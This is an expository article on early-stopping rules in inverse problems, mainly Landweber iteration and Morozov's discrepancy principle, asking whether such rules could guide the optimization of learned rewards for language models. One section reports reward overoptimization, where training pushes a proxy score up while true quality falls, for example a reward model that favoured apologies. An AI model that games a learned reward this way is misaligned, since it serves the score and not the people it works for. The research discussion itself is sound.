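# Stopping rules from inverse problems and the optimization of a learned reward

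## What is being stopped, and why would stopping early help?

A stopping rule is a criterion for ending an iterative computation early. Stopping rules are standard in the mathematics of inverse problems, where the goal is to recover an unknown quantity from indirect and noisy measurements, such as tissue density from X-ray readings or a sharp photograph from a blurred one. In many iterative methods for these problems, the answer improves at first and then gets worse, because the later steps mostly fit the errors in the measurements. Stopping early therefore gives a more accurate answer with less computation. The best-known rules require an estimate of the size of the measurement errors, but not the true answer.

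A similar pattern appears in machine learning. Developers of language models often train a scoring model to imitate human judgements, then adjust the language model to get high scores. The outputs improve at first, but after some point their quality can fall while the score keeps rising. This similarity raises the question of whether stopping rules from inverse problems could help here too.

### Inverse problems and division by small numbers

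An inverse problem has the form y = Ax + noise, where x is the unknown, y is the data and A is a known operator. In image deblurring, x lists the brightness of each pixel in the sharp image, A replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and the noise is the error the camera adds. The noise level δ is a bound on the size of that error, or an estimate of it.

The obvious approach, undoing A, can fail badly, as Embree (2025) shows in *Regularizing Ill-Posed Inverse Problems*. Embree blurred a signal of 100 values, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1% of the data's norm (its overall length as a vector), and inverted the blur exactly. Most of the recovered values were far off. With 1% noise, the result was useless, and the blurred, noisy data gave a better impression of the original. In a second example, a barcode of 570 zeros and ones, Embree added no noise, but the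 rounding errors of ordinary computer arithmetic alone produced values more than 100 times too large.

A two-by-two matrix A from the same text shows the mechanism. Its rows, (1, −0.05) and (1, 0.05), point in nearly the same direction. The unknown (1, 1.25) gives the data (0.9375, 1.0625). If each data value is off by 0.0125, so that the data are (0.95, 1.05), exact inversion returns (1, 1). The error in the second entry is 0.25, twenty times the error in either data value.

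Mathematicians call a problem well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and depends continuously on the data, and ill-posed if any of these conditions fails. In practice, the third condition causes the trouble. *Regularization Methods for Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (Kirisits, Mejri and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers long neglected ill-posed problems because they believed a better measurement setup would always fix them. Most practical inverse problems, including those in medical imaging, turned out to be ill-posed.

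The singular value decomposition makes the instability precise. For any matrix A there are perpendicular directions vᵢ on the side of the unknown, matching directions uᵢ on the side of the data, and singular values λᵢ ≥ 0, such that A turns vᵢ into λᵢuᵢ. Write xᵢ for the component of x along vᵢ, and yᵢ and eᵢ for the components of the data and the noise along uᵢ. The whole problem then falls apart into separate equations between single numbers:

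yᵢ = λᵢxᵢ + eᵢ

Exact inversion divides by λᵢ and returns xᵢ + eᵢ/λᵢ. A singular value of 0.01 thus magnifies the noise in its component a hundredfold.

For a blur, the large singular values correspond to smooth patterns, which averaging hardly changes, and the tiny ones to fine, rapidly alternating detail, which averaging nearly wipes out. In the case that *The Image Deblurring Problem* (2022) examines, the largest and smallest singular values differ by about thirteen orders of magnitude. Random noise spreads about evenly over all components, so the data's fine-detail components are almost pure noise. Inversion divides these components by the smallest singular values.

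Some inverse problems are more ill-posed than others. Differentiating a measured curve is a mild case. In *Regularization of Inverse Problems*, Clason (2020) calculates the singular values as 2/((2n − 1)π), so the magnification of noise grows only linearly with n. When the singular values shrink exponentially, Clason warns that one can generally expect only a very rough approximation.

Regularization is any method that keeps a solution from fitting the noise. The most familiar method adds a penalty on the size of the solution. Early stopping is another. *Modern Regularization Methods for Inverse Problems* (Benning and Burger, 2017) dates the systematic study of early stopping to the 1970s and 1980s.

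### Landweber iteration

The simplest method to stop early is Landweber iteration, which Louis Landweber proposed for ill-posed equations in 1951. It is gradient descent on the squared misfit between Ax and the data. Start from x₀ = 0 and repeat

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Aᵀ(y − Axₖ),

where Aᵀ is the transpose of A, and A is scaled so that no singular value exceeds 1. The bracket is the residual, the data minus what the current iterate predicts for them.

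The effect on a single component is easy to follow. If z is the current value of component i, one step replaces it by z + λᵢ(yᵢ − λᵢz), which equals (1 − λᵢ²)z + λᵢyᵢ. The value that this step leaves unchanged is yᵢ/λᵢ, the naive solution, and each step multiplies the remaining distance to it by 1 − λᵢ². Starting from zero, the iteration has after k steps recovered the fraction

1 − (1 − λᵢ²)ᵏ

of the naive solution in component i. This fraction is the filter factor.

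With λ = 0.9, the filter factor reaches 81% after one step. With λ = 0.1, it takes about 70 steps to reach 50%, and with λ = 0.01, about 6,900. Early stopping works because the iteration recovers the components that the data determine well before those in which division would magnify the noise most.

Subtracting the true xᵢ from the iterate splits the error of each component in two:

- an approximation error of size (1 − λᵢ²)ᵏ|xᵢ|, the part of the truth that has not arrived yet, which shrinks with k;
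- a noise error of size [1 − (1 − λᵢ²)ᵏ]|eᵢ|/λᵢ, which grows with k towards the full error of naive inversion.

Statisticians call the two parts bias and variance. A made-up problem with three components shows how they add up. Its singular values are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01, its true components are 1, 1 and 0.1, and the noise in each data component has mean zero and standard deviation 0.01. The typical (root-mean-square) errors are as follows.

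| Steps k | Approximation error | Noise error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| 380 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| no stopping | 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The total falls to a tenth of its starting value and then climbs most of the way back, a pattern called semiconvergence. The two parts are about equal at the best k. This agrees with *Bandlimited signal reconstruction from orthogonally-projected data* (2025), which roughly describes the stopping point as where the two terms are of similar order.

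Nobody can apply that description directly, because the approximation error depends on the unknown x. If the third true component were 1 instead of 0.1, with A and the noise unchanged, the best stopping time would move from about 380 steps to about 6,900, because the fine detail would be strong enough to justify the extra steps. The best k also depends on the algorithm. For one noisy tomography problem, *A multi-level preconditioned Krylov method* (2013) found the smallest error after 3,000 iterations of a Landweber-type method, 100 of a faster method, and 14 of an accelerated version of that faster method. The residual alone does not show when to stop either, because under Landweber iteration it keeps shrinking even after the error has passed its minimum.

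The stopping point can be somewhat imprecise. Hansen, Jørgensen and Rasmussen (2021), in *Stopping Rules for Algebraic Iterative Reconstruction Methods in Computed Tomography*, observe that the error curve in tomography is usually very flat near its lowest point, so a few iterations too many make hardly any difference. In the three-component problem, any k between 300 and 600 keeps the error below 0.15.

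What a rule should achieve, then, is to come close to the best iterate without knowing which one it is. An oracle inequality makes this exact. The "oracle" is an imaginary statistician who knows x and picks the k with the smallest expected error. If k̂ is the choice that a rule makes from the data, the ideal form of the inequality, as Blanchard, Hoffmann and Reiß (2016), in *Optimal adaptation for early stopping in statistical inverse problems*, state it, is

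E‖x_k̂ − x‖² ≤ C · minₖ E‖xₖ − x‖² for every x,

where E is the average over the noise and C is a constant that does not depend on x. In the three-component problem, C = 4 would guarantee a typical error of at most 0.29, twice the oracle's 0.14. Weaker versions add a remainder: *A Statistical view of Iterative Methods for Linear Inverse Problems* proves one for Landweber iteration with an extra term of order 1/n, n being the number of observations.

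An oracle inequality compares the chosen iterate only with other iterates of the same method, so it doesn't guarantee a good result when every iterate is poor. Its strength is that it holds for each individual x, whether or not x is smooth or otherwise convenient.

### Learned rewards

In the second setting, developers optimize a policy, a system that produces outputs at random with certain probabilities. For a language model, the outputs are answers to a prompt. Developers want to maximize the true reward r, which is how good an answer is by the standards of the people it should serve. No formula for r exists, so they learn a substitute for it.

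They begin by showing people pairs of answers and asking which is better. The usual model of the replies, named after Bradley and Terry, sets the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b at

1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))).

When two answers have equal rewards, each is preferred half the time, and an answer whose reward is higher by 2 is preferred about 88% of the time. Fitting this model to the recorded choices yields the proxy reward r̂. In practice, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, developers modify a language model to output a single score and train it to score the preferred answer of each pair higher. The formula involves only differences in reward, so comparisons cannot determine the overall level of r̂. A constant error does no harm, because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a proxy equal to r plus a constant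 still ranks all answers correctly.

Then comes the optimization. The starting point is a reference policy π₀, typically the language model before this stage of training. Developers look for a policy π with a high average proxy reward that has not moved too far from π₀, and they measure the move by the KL divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π shifts probability to answers that π₀ rarely gives. With a penalty weight of 1/t on this divergence, the best policy has a closed form, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives in equivalent notation:

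πₜ(a) proportional to π₀(a) · exp(t r̂(a)).

This is the tilted policy, and t is the optimization strength. At t = 0 it is the reference policy, and as t grows, the probability concentrates on the answers with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n is a cruder method that draws n answers from π₀ and keeps the one that has the highest proxy reward. A larger n means stronger optimization.

Because r̂ has errors, optimizing it favours answers that it scores too highly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) documents a reward model that inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) attributes part of the problem to a mismatch of purposes, since developers fit the reward to predict comparisons but then use it to train a policy.

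*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, which have reference probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true rewards 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy mixes 60% true reward with 40% of a spurious feature. If only the rare third answer has this feature, at strength 1, the proxy rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest. The proxy still looks informative under the reference policy because it ranks the two common answers correctly.

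Tilting the policy helps at first. The average true reward rises from 0.74 at t = 0 to 0.82 near t = 11, as probability moves from the second answer to the first. But throughout, the probability of the third answer, which is bad, grows relative to both. The average true reward falls to 0.67 by t = 30, below where it started, and to 0.47 by t = 50, when the bad answer has 86% of the probability. The average proxy reward rises the whole time.

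Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton demonstrated it for language models in 2023, although, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, their "ground truth" was a fixed reward model standing in for human judges. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern across different training methods and model sizes. However, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives conditions under which the true reward can instead improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then recover. A stopping rule for rewards would therefore have to handle a true-reward curve that might have no peak or might peak at the very start.

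In both settings, the person deciding when to stop sees the residual or the proxy reward improve throughout. They can't see what matters, which is the error in the estimate of x or the true reward. In inverse problems, under suitable conditions, they can use the noise level δ to decide when to stop without knowing x. A learned reward also has an error, and developers can at least try to estimate its size, for instance by checking the proxy against fresh human judgements. If they knew its size, could they use it to decide when to stop without knowing the true reward?

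## How does the discrepancy principle decide when to stop?

The discrepancy principle compares the size of the residual with the noise level, both of which are available during the computation. The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Morozov proposed it in the 1960s, when, as Benning and Burger recount, Andrei Tikhonov and other Soviet mathematicians were laying the foundations of regularization theory. The principle holds that an iterate should fit the data about as well as the true x does, and no better.

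Write y^δ for the noisy data. The noise level δ bounds their error in the Euclidean norm, so ‖y^δ − Ax‖ ≤ δ. Within this bound the noise may take any form, including the worst possible one (random noise needs a separate treatment). Morozov's rule fixes a number τ somewhat above 1 and stops at the first k for which

‖Axₖ − y^δ‖ ≤ τδ.

Checking this costs nothing extra, because Landweber iteration computes the residual at every step anyway.

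The residual of the true x is the noise, which can be as large as δ. Every candidate with a residual of at most δ is therefore compatible with the data, and lowering the residual further, say to δ/100, gives no more evidence that a candidate is the true x. If the data themselves are no larger than τδ, the rule stops at k = 0 and returns zero. Clason remarks that such data are indistinguishable from noise and that it is best not to attempt a reconstruction from them.

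The factor τ sets the threshold above δ because the residual might never fall to δ itself. When there are more measurements than unknowns, for example, some of the noise may point in directions that A cannot produce, and no iterate can fit that part. As Nair, Schock and Tautenhahn (2003) explain in *Morozov's Discrepancy Principle under General Source Conditions*, the residual then shrinks only to the size of that part, which can be as large as δ.

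### Why the steps before stopping help

A short calculation shows that Landweber iteration improves the solution as long as the residual is large compared with the noise. Let rₖ = y^δ − Axₖ be the residual after k steps (the subscript distinguishes it from the true reward r), and let e = y^δ − Ax be the noise. As before, the largest singular value of A, written ‖A‖, is at most 1. The next iterate is xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Aᵀrₖ, so its squared error is

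‖xₖ₊₁ − x‖² = ‖xₖ − x‖² + 2⟨xₖ − x, Aᵀrₖ⟩ + ‖Aᵀrₖ‖²,

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. Moving Aᵀ to the other side of the inner product turns the middle term into 2⟨Axₖ − Ax, rₖ⟩. Since Axₖ − Ax = e − rₖ, this equals 2⟨e, rₖ⟩ − 2‖rₖ‖², which is at most 2δ‖rₖ‖ − 2‖rₖ‖². The last term is at most ‖rₖ‖², because ‖A‖ ≤ 1. Adding up gives

‖xₖ₊₁ − x‖² − ‖xₖ − x‖² ≤ ‖rₖ‖(2δ − ‖rₖ‖).

When the residual norm ‖rₖ‖ exceeds twice the noise level δ, the right-hand side is negative, so the step brings the iterate closer to the true x, whatever x is. Below 2δ, a step can increase the error, but it adds at most δ² to the squared error, because the right-hand side is never larger than δ².

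This explains why Clason recommends a τ between 1 and 2. With a τ above 2, the rule could stop while the next step was still certain to help. A τ below 2 allows some steps that are not certain to help, but it can recover more of x.

The proof uses a residual that can be computed at every step and a bound δ on the noise in the same norm as that residual, but it does not use any knowledge of x. A similar rule for learned rewards would need substitutes for the residual and the noise bound.

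The rule also stops after a finite number of steps. With exact data, the same calculation shows that each step lowers the squared error by at least the squared residual. The squared error starts at ‖x‖² and cannot fall below zero, and the residual shrinks from step to step, so after k steps the residual is at most ‖x‖/√k. Noise adds at most δ to it. The residual is therefore below τδ once k reaches

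‖x‖² / ((τ − 1)²δ²).

This bound grows without limit as τ approaches 1, and halving the noise quadruples it. It covers the worst case and is usually very pessimistic.

### A worked example

In this example, A = diag(1, 0.5, 0.1) multiplies the three components of x by 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The true x is (1, 1, 1), so the exact data are (1, 0.5, 0.1). The noisy data are (1.02, 0.48, 0.15), so the noise is (0.02, −0.02, 0.05), with size δ = √0.0033 ≈ 0.057. With τ = 1.1, the rule stops when the residual falls to τδ ≈ 0.063.

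| Step k | Residual | Third component of xₖ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.137 | 0 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 0.138 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 27 | 0.114 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 87 (rule stops) | 0.063 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 109 (best step) | 0.050 | 1.00 | 0.045 |
| 200 | 0.020 | 1.30 | 0.30 |
| convergence | 0 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

The first component reaches its final value after one step and the second after a few dozen. After that, only the third component changes, moving towards 0.15/0.1 = 1.5 and passing the true value of 1 near step 109. The rule stops at step 87 with an error of 0.13, which is three times the smallest possible error but about a quarter of the error at convergence.

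The inequality guarantees improvement for the first 27 steps, after which the residual is below 2δ ≈ 0.115, but the error actually falls for 109 steps. For the first step, the inequality guarantees that the squared error drops from 3 to at most 1.84, and it actually drops to 1.55. The bound on the number of steps is much looser, allowing about 91,000 when the rule takes 87.

The best iterate has a residual of 0.050, which is smaller than δ. By step 109 the iteration has fitted the first two data values exactly, including their noise, so the whole residual comes from the third. The rule depends only on the size of the total residual, so it stops 22 steps too soon.

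The rule does worse if the noise in the third data value has the opposite sign. The data are then (1.02, 0.48, 0.05) with the same δ, so the third value is now smaller than δ and could be pure noise. The rule stops at step 9, when the third component has reached only 0.04, and the error is 0.96. Running to convergence would have given an error of 0.50. Any rule designed to work for every possible noise vector of size δ will have such losses, because the same data could have come from a truth whose third component is zero.

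The rule depends on a correct noise level, δ. The next table shows the results for the original data when the value used for δ is wrong.

| Value entered for δ | Rule stops at step | Error |
|---|---|---|
| one tenth of the true value | 316 | 0.44 |
| half | 155 | 0.19 |
| correct | 87 | 0.13 |
| double | 18 | 0.75 |
| triple | 5 | 0.96 |

In this example an overestimate of the noise level leads to a larger error than an underestimate, but only because the smallest singular value, 0.1, is fairly large. If it were 0.01, with the same truth and the same noise, the error at convergence would be about 5, almost three times the error of returning zero. In general, if the value entered is at least twice the true δ, every step taken is an improvement, so the result is never worse than the starting point. An underestimate has no such guarantee, and if the threshold drops below the part of the noise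 that A cannot produce, the iteration never stops. Leaving out the noise level isn't a general solution either, since, as Clason reports, Anatoly Bakushinskii proved in 1985 that no rule based on the data alone can guarantee convergence for an ill-posed problem.

### How the error depends on the noise

A user might hope for a formula that turns δ into a bound on the final error. For ill-posed problems, no such formula holds for every x, since the error can shrink arbitrarily slowly as the noise goes to zero. A bound requires an assumption about x. The standard one is a source condition:

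x = (AᵀA)^(ν/2) w for some w with ‖w‖ ≤ ρ.

In the singular value decomposition, this means xᵢ = λᵢ^ν wᵢ. The components that A shrinks nearly to zero must be small in x, and the larger ν is, the smaller they must be. Since these components usually represent fine detail, a source condition is a smoothness assumption. For example, if A integrates a function, solving the problem means differentiating a measured curve. Clason shows that in this case the condition with ν = 2 gives x a second derivative of size at most ρ.

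A source condition limits how well any method can do. Suppose x points along a single singular direction with singular value λ and has length ρλ^ν, the most that the condition allows. Then Ax has length ρλ^(ν+1). If this equals δ, then both x and −x are compatible with data that are exactly zero, and whatever answer a method returns is at least ‖x‖ away from one of them. Solving for λ gives

‖x‖ = δ^(ν/(ν+1)) ρ^(1/(ν+1)).

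No method can guarantee a smaller error at this noise level. With ν = 1 the expression is √(δρ), so reducing the noise by a factor of 100 reduces the guaranteed error by a factor of 10. With ν = 2, the factor is about 22. Even for very smooth solutions, the guaranteed error shrinks more slowly than the noise.

Landweber iteration stopped by the discrepancy principle achieves this rate, up to a constant factor, for every ν > 0 and every τ > 1. The proof treats the approximation error and the noise error separately.

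- For the approximation error, consider the iterate that the same number of steps would produce from exact data. When the rule stops, this iterate misses the exact data by at most (τ + 1)δ. Under a source condition, a small misfit in the data implies a small error in x, because x has little weight in the components that A suppresses. The result is the optimal rate times a constant.
- The noise error after k steps is at most √k · δ, so it is small if the rule stops soon enough. One step earlier, the residual was still above τδ, of which noise can explain only δ. At least (τ − 1)δ must have come from parts of x not yet recovered. For a smooth x these parts vanish quickly, so k can't be larger than a constant times (ρ/δ)^(2/(ν+1)). Inserting this into √k · δ gives the optimal rate again.

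In the three-component problem, the true vector (1, 1, 1) satisfies the condition for every ν, as does any vector with finitely many components when A has no zero singular values, but ρ may be large. For ν = 1, it requires w = (1, 2, 10), so ρ ≈ 10.2 and √(δρ) ≈ 0.77. The error with the original data is 0.13, well below this value. The error with the reversed noise is 0.96, slightly above it, which the constant factor in the bound permits.

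The discrepancy principle does not require knowing ν or ρ. Fixing the number of steps in advance would require both, since the right number is of order (ρ/δ)^(2/(ν+1)). The rule uses the observed residual instead. The residual falls quickly when x is smooth, so the iteration stops early, and it stays above the threshold for longer when x has much fine detail.

Nair and colleagues extend this result to smoothness assumptions other than powers. They show that for several standard methods, including Tikhonov regularization, the error under Morozov's rule is at most τ + 1 times the best possible bound (2.1 times for τ = 1.1) if the function describing the smoothness is concave. Their theorem includes logarithmic source conditions, which suit problems whose singular values shrink exponentially. The guarantees are much weaker under these conditions, and in a typical case reducing δ/ρ from 10⁻²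 to 10⁻⁴ only halves the error bound.

### Where Tikhonov regularization saturates

The rule can also set the strength of a penalty. Tikhonov regularization minimizes ‖Ax − y^δ‖² + α‖x‖², and the discrepancy principle picks the largest α for which the residual is at most τδ. The guarantee is more limited than for Landweber iteration, because smoothness of x beyond ν = 1 does not improve the rate, which remains at √δ. This effect is called saturation.

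The filter factors cause this. Tikhonov regularization misses the fraction α/(λᵢ² + α) of the solution's component i. Even for a large singular value, this fraction shrinks only in proportion to α, while the fraction that Landweber iteration misses, (1 − λᵢ²)ᵏ, shrinks exponentially in k. Tikhonov regularization therefore cannot take full advantage of a very smooth x, however α is chosen. Clason proves that no choice of α based on δ alone makes the worst-case error shrink faster than δ^(2/3) unless x = 0. This limit corresponds to ν = 2.

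Morozov's rule reaches its limit earlier, at ν = 1, because A multiplies each component of the error by another λᵢ before it appears in the residual. In the residual, a solution of smoothness ν therefore looks like one of smoothness ν + 1, which reaches the limit of 2 when ν = 1. Modified rules that measure the residual in a different norm recover the missing range. Landweber iteration does not have this problem.

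### Nonlinear problems

Many inverse problems have the form F(x) = y with a nonlinear F. An example is to find the coefficient q in the differential equation −u″ + qu = 10 from measurements of its solution u. Landweber iteration still works if each step uses the derivative of F at the current iterate in place of A:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + F′(xₖ)ᵀ(y^δ − F(xₖ)),

with a suitable step size. But the proof of improvement needs an extra assumption, since a linear approximation of F could point in the wrong direction. The usual assumption is the tangential cone condition, which requires that near the solution

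‖F(z) − F(x) − F′(x)(z − x)‖ ≤ η‖F(z) − F(x)‖ for some η < 1.

In words, the error of the linear approximation is at most a fraction η of the actual change in F. The threshold has to allow for this error, so the theory requires τ > (1 + η)/(1 − η). For a linear problem, η = 0 and the requirement is τ > 1, as before. With η = 0.5, τ must exceed 3, so the iteration has to stop while the residual is still three times the noise level.

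Under this condition, the rule stops after finitely many steps, and the stopped iterates converge to a solution as the noise vanishes. *Convergence Rates of Landweber-Type Methods for Inverse Problems in Banach Spaces* (Jin, 2024) summarizes the classical convergence rate for nonlinear Landweber iteration, which is δ^(ν/(ν+1)) for ν up to 1. This result also assumes that the derivative of F changes in a controlled way near the solution and that the starting point is close enough. Jin proves the rate √δ for a wider family of methods, with variable step sizes and penalties that favour, for example, sparse or piecewise constant solutions.

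Methods faster than Landweber iteration can also amplify noise faster. Anderson acceleration, for instance, extrapolates the next iterate from a combination of several recent ones. The coefficients can be large and of both signs, and the residual can fall whether the extrapolation is recovering x or fitting noise. *Anderson-Accelerated Landweber Iteration with Regularization Guarantees for Nonlinear Ill-Posed Problems* (Gao, Lu and Tian, 2026) solves this problem by limiting the extrapolation. At each step, the method computes both an accelerated proposal and an ordinary Landweber step with a safe step size. It then moves from the Landweber point towards the proposal, up to a maximum distance, and these maximum distances have a finite sum over all steps.

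With this restriction, the proof has the same structure as the classical one. Until the rule stops, each safe step lowers the squared error by at least a fixed multiple of the squared residual, and the corrections can undo only a limited amount of this progress. Gao and colleagues prove that the discrepancy principle stops the method after at most a constant times 1/δ² steps and that the results converge to a solution. Under further assumptions similar to Jin's, they obtain the rate √δ.

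Their experiments agree with the theory, although the gain in speed varies. In a test problem that satisfies the assumptions, the error shrank roughly like δ^0.48 at low noise levels, close to the predicted exponent of 0.5. In one reconstruction of a coefficient q with sharp jumps, plain Landweber iteration solved about 1,446 differential equations on average, the new method 999, and unrestricted acceleration only 352, all with similar errors. The safeguard therefore prevented most of the possible speedup. In a two-dimensional problem with complete measurements, the new method was faster than unrestricted acceleration. The method is hard to apply in practice because it needs an upper bound on η, which users rarely know accurately.

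### Untrained neural networks

The discrepancy principle also applies when a neural network represents the solution. One example is the deep image prior, an image-processing technique that uses a network that has not been trained on any images. The network's weights start at random values, and gradient descent adjusts them until the output, after A is applied to it (blurring, for example), matches the measured data. Such networks tend to fit natural image structure before noise, so early stopping matters here too.

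*Early Stopping of Untrained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Jahn and Jin, 2024) analyses a two-layer network for linear inverse problems. Gradient descent stops at the first iterate whose residual is at most a fixed multiple, above 1, of the noise level δ. With high probability over the random starting weights, the error is then at most a constant times δ + δ^(ν/(ν+1)) ρ^(1/(ν+1)), essentially the same rate as for Landweber iteration. The rates are so close because the weights of a very wide network hardly change during training, so the network behaves almost like a linear model and the linear theory carries over.

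The theorem requires the network to be wider than any real one. Its formula gives a width of more than 10⁶⁰ when the data have norm 1, the noise level is 0.01 and the threshold is twice the noise level. The proof also assumes that the network and the operator A share the same singular directions, in a suitable sense, though Jahn and Jin report that the rule worked equally well in their experiments without this alignment. The theorem therefore explains why the rule works in an idealized limit, but the evidence for networks of practical size is experimental.

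## What changes when the noise is random?

Morozov's proof covers every noise vector up to a known size, including the most harmful one. But measurement errors are usually random, and so are many inconsistencies in the human judgements behind a learned reward. Random noise is very unlikely to take its most harmful form, which allows better stopping rules. Randomness creates a new difficulty, though, because the residual of a good iterate then consists almost entirely of noise.

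The standard model is white noise, in which each of the D data components has its own independent, normally distributed error with mean zero. Here δ is the standard deviation of the error in a single component, not a bound on the total. The squared norm of the noise is a sum of D terms that average δ² each, so it averages Dδ², with a standard deviation of √(2D)·δ². For D = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.014.

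The total noise grows with the number of data components, even if each component is as accurate as before. In the idealized case of infinitely many components, the norm of the noise is infinite. Hucker and Reiß (2024) note in *Early stopping for conjugate gradients in statistical inverse problems* that the discrepancy principle then has no meaning.

For finite D, one could apply Morozov's rule with √D·δ as the noise bound, but this ignores how random noise is distributed. With τ = 1.1 and the numbers above, the rule stops when the squared residual falls to 1.21. Noise accounts for about 1 of this, so the rule can stop while the fit still misses a signal with a squared size of 0.21, which is 2,100 times the noise variance of a single component. The bounded-noise theory needs such a margin because all the noise might lie in the direction that A suppresses most, whereas white noise spreads evenly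 over all directions and its total size is predictable to within about 1.4%.

### A threshold that balances bias and variance

The calculation is simplest for truncated SVD, a method that recovers one singular component per step. After k steps, the iterate xₖ has the naive value yᵢ/λᵢ in the first k components and zero in the others. The squared residual is the sum of yᵢ² over the components not yet used, and its average is

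E‖y − Axₖ‖² = bₖ² + (D − k)δ², where bₖ² = Σ_{i>k} λᵢ²xᵢ².

The term bₖ² is the squared prediction bias, the part of Ax that the iterate has not reached. Only this term depends on the unknown x, so subtracting the other term, (D − k)δ², from the observed squared residual gives an estimate of the squared bias. After 300 steps, for example, the noise term is 0.97, so a squared residual of 1.05 gives an estimated squared bias of 0.08.

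The iterate has also fitted the noise in the first k components, which adds a variance of kδ² (here 0.03) to its squared prediction error. The bias is still larger, so it makes sense to continue. The bias and variance are equal on average when the squared residual is Dδ². *Early stopping for statistical inverse problems via truncated SVD estimation* (Blanchard, Hoffmann and Reiß, 2018) recommends this threshold, with no safety factor.

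Stopping where the squared bias equals the variance gives a mean squared error at most twice the smallest error at any step. At earlier steps the squared bias is at least as large as it is at the stopping point, and at later steps the variance is at least as large. Since the two terms each make up half the error at the stopping point, the error at any other step is at least half that error.

For Landweber iteration with filter factors φᵢ, the noise term to subtract is δ²Σ(1 − φᵢ)². With the threshold Dδ², the squared bias at stopping is on average δ²Σ(2φᵢ − φᵢ²), and the variance is δ²Σφᵢ². The squared bias is larger than the variance whenever some components are only partly fitted, so the rule tends to stop somewhat early. Blanchard and colleagues report that a slightly lower threshold gives much better results in practice.

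With random noise, users can often estimate δ from the data. If A suppresses some components so strongly that λᵢxᵢ is negligible, the average of yᵢ² over those components is close to δ². Bakushinskii's theorem rules out stopping rules that don't use the noise level, but it concerns worst-case noise, so it doesn't rule out this approach. The estimate has to be accurate, though, because the guarantees for the rule allow an error in the threshold of order √D·δ², which is about 1% of the threshold when D = 10,000. Averaging over 5,000 components of pure noise gives δ² to within about 2%.

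### Why the rule cannot find a very early optimum

The squared residual fluctuates by about √(2D)·δ² from one data set to another, while each step of truncated SVD adds only δ² to the prediction variance. With D = 10,000, the fluctuation is as large as the variance added by about 141 steps, so we cannot use the residual to find the best stopping point if it is at step 43.

Suppose x has almost nothing beyond its 43rd component. Whether the rule stops in time then depends on whether the total noise is above or below average. In about one case in six, the noise is more than one standard deviation above average, and the rule continues past step 141. If the singular values are 1/√i, the noise variance in the recovered x at step 141 is about ten times what it was at step 43.

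Raising the threshold would prevent this but would make the rule miss weak signals. Blanchard and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that every rule that decides from the iterates so far and their residuals faces this tradeoff. Their proof compares two possible true signals.

- Take a truth whose best stopping point is very early, and suppose that a rule does well on it. The rule must then have a reasonable chance of stopping by some step j, where j is a fixed multiple of the best stopping point.
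- Now add a signal in component j + 1 with a squared size of c√D·δ² in the data, where c is a small constant. The first j data components stay the same and the squared residual changes by less than its random fluctuation, so the rule still stops by step j about as often as before.
- When it does, it misses a signal whose squared size in x is c√D·δ²/λ²ⱼ₊₁. One more step would have recovered this signal, with a total noise variance of at most (j + 1)δ²/λ²ⱼ₊₁.

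The loss exceeds that variance by a factor of c√D/(j + 1), which is large when j is much smaller than √D. So a rule can attain the best possible error rates for two different degrees of smoothness only if the best stopping point for the rougher one is at least of order √D. Without access to the residual, no rule can adapt to different degrees of smoothness, because the components not yet computed could be arbitrarily large.

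The remedy is to run a minimum number of steps, of order √D, before checking the residual. If the residual already meets the stopping criterion at the first check, the best iterate may be an earlier one, and a conventional selection method can choose among the iterates already computed. Blanchard and colleagues use the Akaike information criterion, which here estimates each iterate's reconstruction error up to a constant. They prove that, with a minimum of order √D·log D, this two-step procedure does nearly as well as the best of all D iterates.

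They tested the rule with and without a minimum number of steps, using D = 10,000, δ = 0.01 and singular values 1/√i. Without a minimum, the rule's error averaged about twice the smallest possible error for a very smooth truth, where the best stopping point was step 43. It came close to the smallest error for a smooth and a rough truth, where the best stopping points were steps 504 and 1,331. The two-step procedure set a minimum of 329 steps, which the rule exceeds about 1% of the time on pure noise. For the very smooth truth, the rule went past this minimum in 6 of 1,000 runs, and the selection step considerably improved the results in the others. The two-step procedure was about 30 times faster than computing the criterion for all 10,000 iterates.

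### Prediction error and reconstruction error

The residual contains information about the prediction error, ‖A(xₖ − x)‖, which measures how well the iterate reproduces noise-free data. In an inverse problem, the goal is usually a small reconstruction error, ‖xₖ − x‖. These errors can differ greatly. For example, an error of 1 in a component with singular value 0.01 adds 1 to the squared reconstruction error but only 0.0001 to the squared prediction error.

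For the prediction error, the guarantee is very general. If κ is the threshold for the squared residual and k̂ the step at which the rule stops, Blanchard and colleagues prove for truncated SVD that

E‖A(x_k̂ − x)‖² ≤ C · (minₖ E‖A(xₖ − x)‖² + √D·δ² + |κ − Dδ²|).

This holds for every x and all positive singular values, with a numerical constant C. The term √D·δ² comes from the fluctuation of the residual, and the last term accounts for an inaccurate noise level.

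The corresponding result for the reconstruction error is

E‖x_k̂ − x‖² ≤ C · min_{k≥√D} E‖xₖ − x‖²,

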